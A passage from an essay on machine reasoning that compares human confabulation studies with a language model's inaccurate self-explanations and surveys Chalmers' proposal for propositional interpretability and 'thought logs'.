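People also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in a well-known 1977 article. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' qualities. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked whether it might have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

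They also discussed a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which is closer to reasoning. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and the task was to tie them together. The solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging as if by accident. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most didn't mention the swinging cord when they explained how they had thought of the solution. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

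Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on common beliefs about what usually causes it rather than on a direct view of their own minds. Their evidence was that people who had only heard about a situation tended to give the same explanations as those who had been in it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something very similar about the model that "carried the 1".

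Maier's subjects solved a real problem but were wrong about what had helped them, and we don't conclude from their mistake that they weren't reasoning. The shoppers, by contrast, had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings and made up reasons afterwards. So people can give a false account of their thinking whether they thought well or hardly at all, and the same is true of the model. It added 36 and 59 by a method that works but described a different one, and when it gave the cosine it apparently had no method to describe. A critic who cites a model's false explanation as proof that it doesn't reason needs to say which of these cases that explanation resembles.

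The likeness has limits. Nisbett and Wilson didn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons, and someone who has just done long division on paper can usually say correctly how she did it. If Boghossian is right that people draw inferences consciously, at least some of our access to our own reasons is part of reasoning itself, and a machine that only guessed at its reasons would lack an important part of reasoning. But his view doesn't require people to be good at explaining their conclusions afterwards, which is mostly what these experiments tested.

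### Finding out what a system believes

We can know that a Texas feature is active in a model without knowing what the model is doing with the idea of Texas. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to find a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or supposing that something is true, or wanting it to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, the system might believe it, aim to make it true, or only suppose it for the sake of argument.

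He sets the long-term goal of producing a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. An extended log would also record reasons, by linking one attitude to another wherever the first played a substantial part in producing the second. The woman's log might contain "it rained" at 95% confidence and "if it rained, the streets are wet" at 99%, both linked to "the streets are wet" at 94% or a little more (0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94).

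Philosophers used to discuss this as a thought experiment about people. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out from those facts what he believed, wanted and meant. Lewis didn't think anyone could do this in practice, since nobody has such complete knowledge of a person. Chalmers observes that we come close to having it for a neural network. This knowledge could let us find out whether a model has beliefs and draws conclusions from them, although Vannacci treats it as a reason not to credit the model with intelligence.

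To infer a machine's beliefs from the numbers inside it, we need a theory of what gives an inner state its meaning. Most theories appeal to what the state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. A state probably has something to do with cats if it becomes active only when cats are around, or if the system looks for cats when researchers strengthen it.

Chalmers discusses two experiments, each of which uses one of these ideas. In the first, researchers found the part of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The model also began to output advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is what someone who believed the tower was there would advise. But when a prompt began with Rome and had to be completed with the name of a tower there, the model didn't supply the Eiffel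 Tower, so the change was narrower than a change of belief would be in a person.

In the other, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. A probe might find that the numbers indicated a black piece on a certain square. The numbers might only have been correlated with the board, so the researchers changed them to indicate a white piece there, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The network therefore seems to use the same information about the board that the probe reads, which makes it much more reasonable to say that the network represents the board.

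Both methods work only for propositions that researchers have thought of in advance. Later methods find names and countries separately and then detect which belong together, so they can identify "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that sentence. This is still far from an open-ended log, which Chalmers expects to take decades. Since a system may have infinitely many beliefs (anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*), a log would have to omit most of them.

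A successful log wouldn't prove that a machine has a mind. Chalmers deliberately defines the attitudes broadly enough to include a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Searle would say that the log describes what the states mean to *us*. Ross would say that no physical facts could make the states definite enough for logic, and the theories of meaning that Chalmers relies on do leave some cases undecided.

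For someone who accepts that physical states can have content, though, a log with reasons could settle a good deal. Researchers could look for the sentence-like states and the built-in rule that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. The taking condition is harder to test, because the log of someone who thought of wet streets out of habit would also show a link between "it rained" and "the streets are wet." Researchers could alter the belief that connects the two, so that the system no longer represented rain as wetting the streets, perhaps because the streets were now under a roof. A habit would still produce the old conclusion. If the system dropped the conclusion, and did the same with other premises on unfamiliar subjects, its conclusions would depend on what supported them. A defender of the taking condition would then have to explain what more a thinker does when she takes one thing to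 support another.
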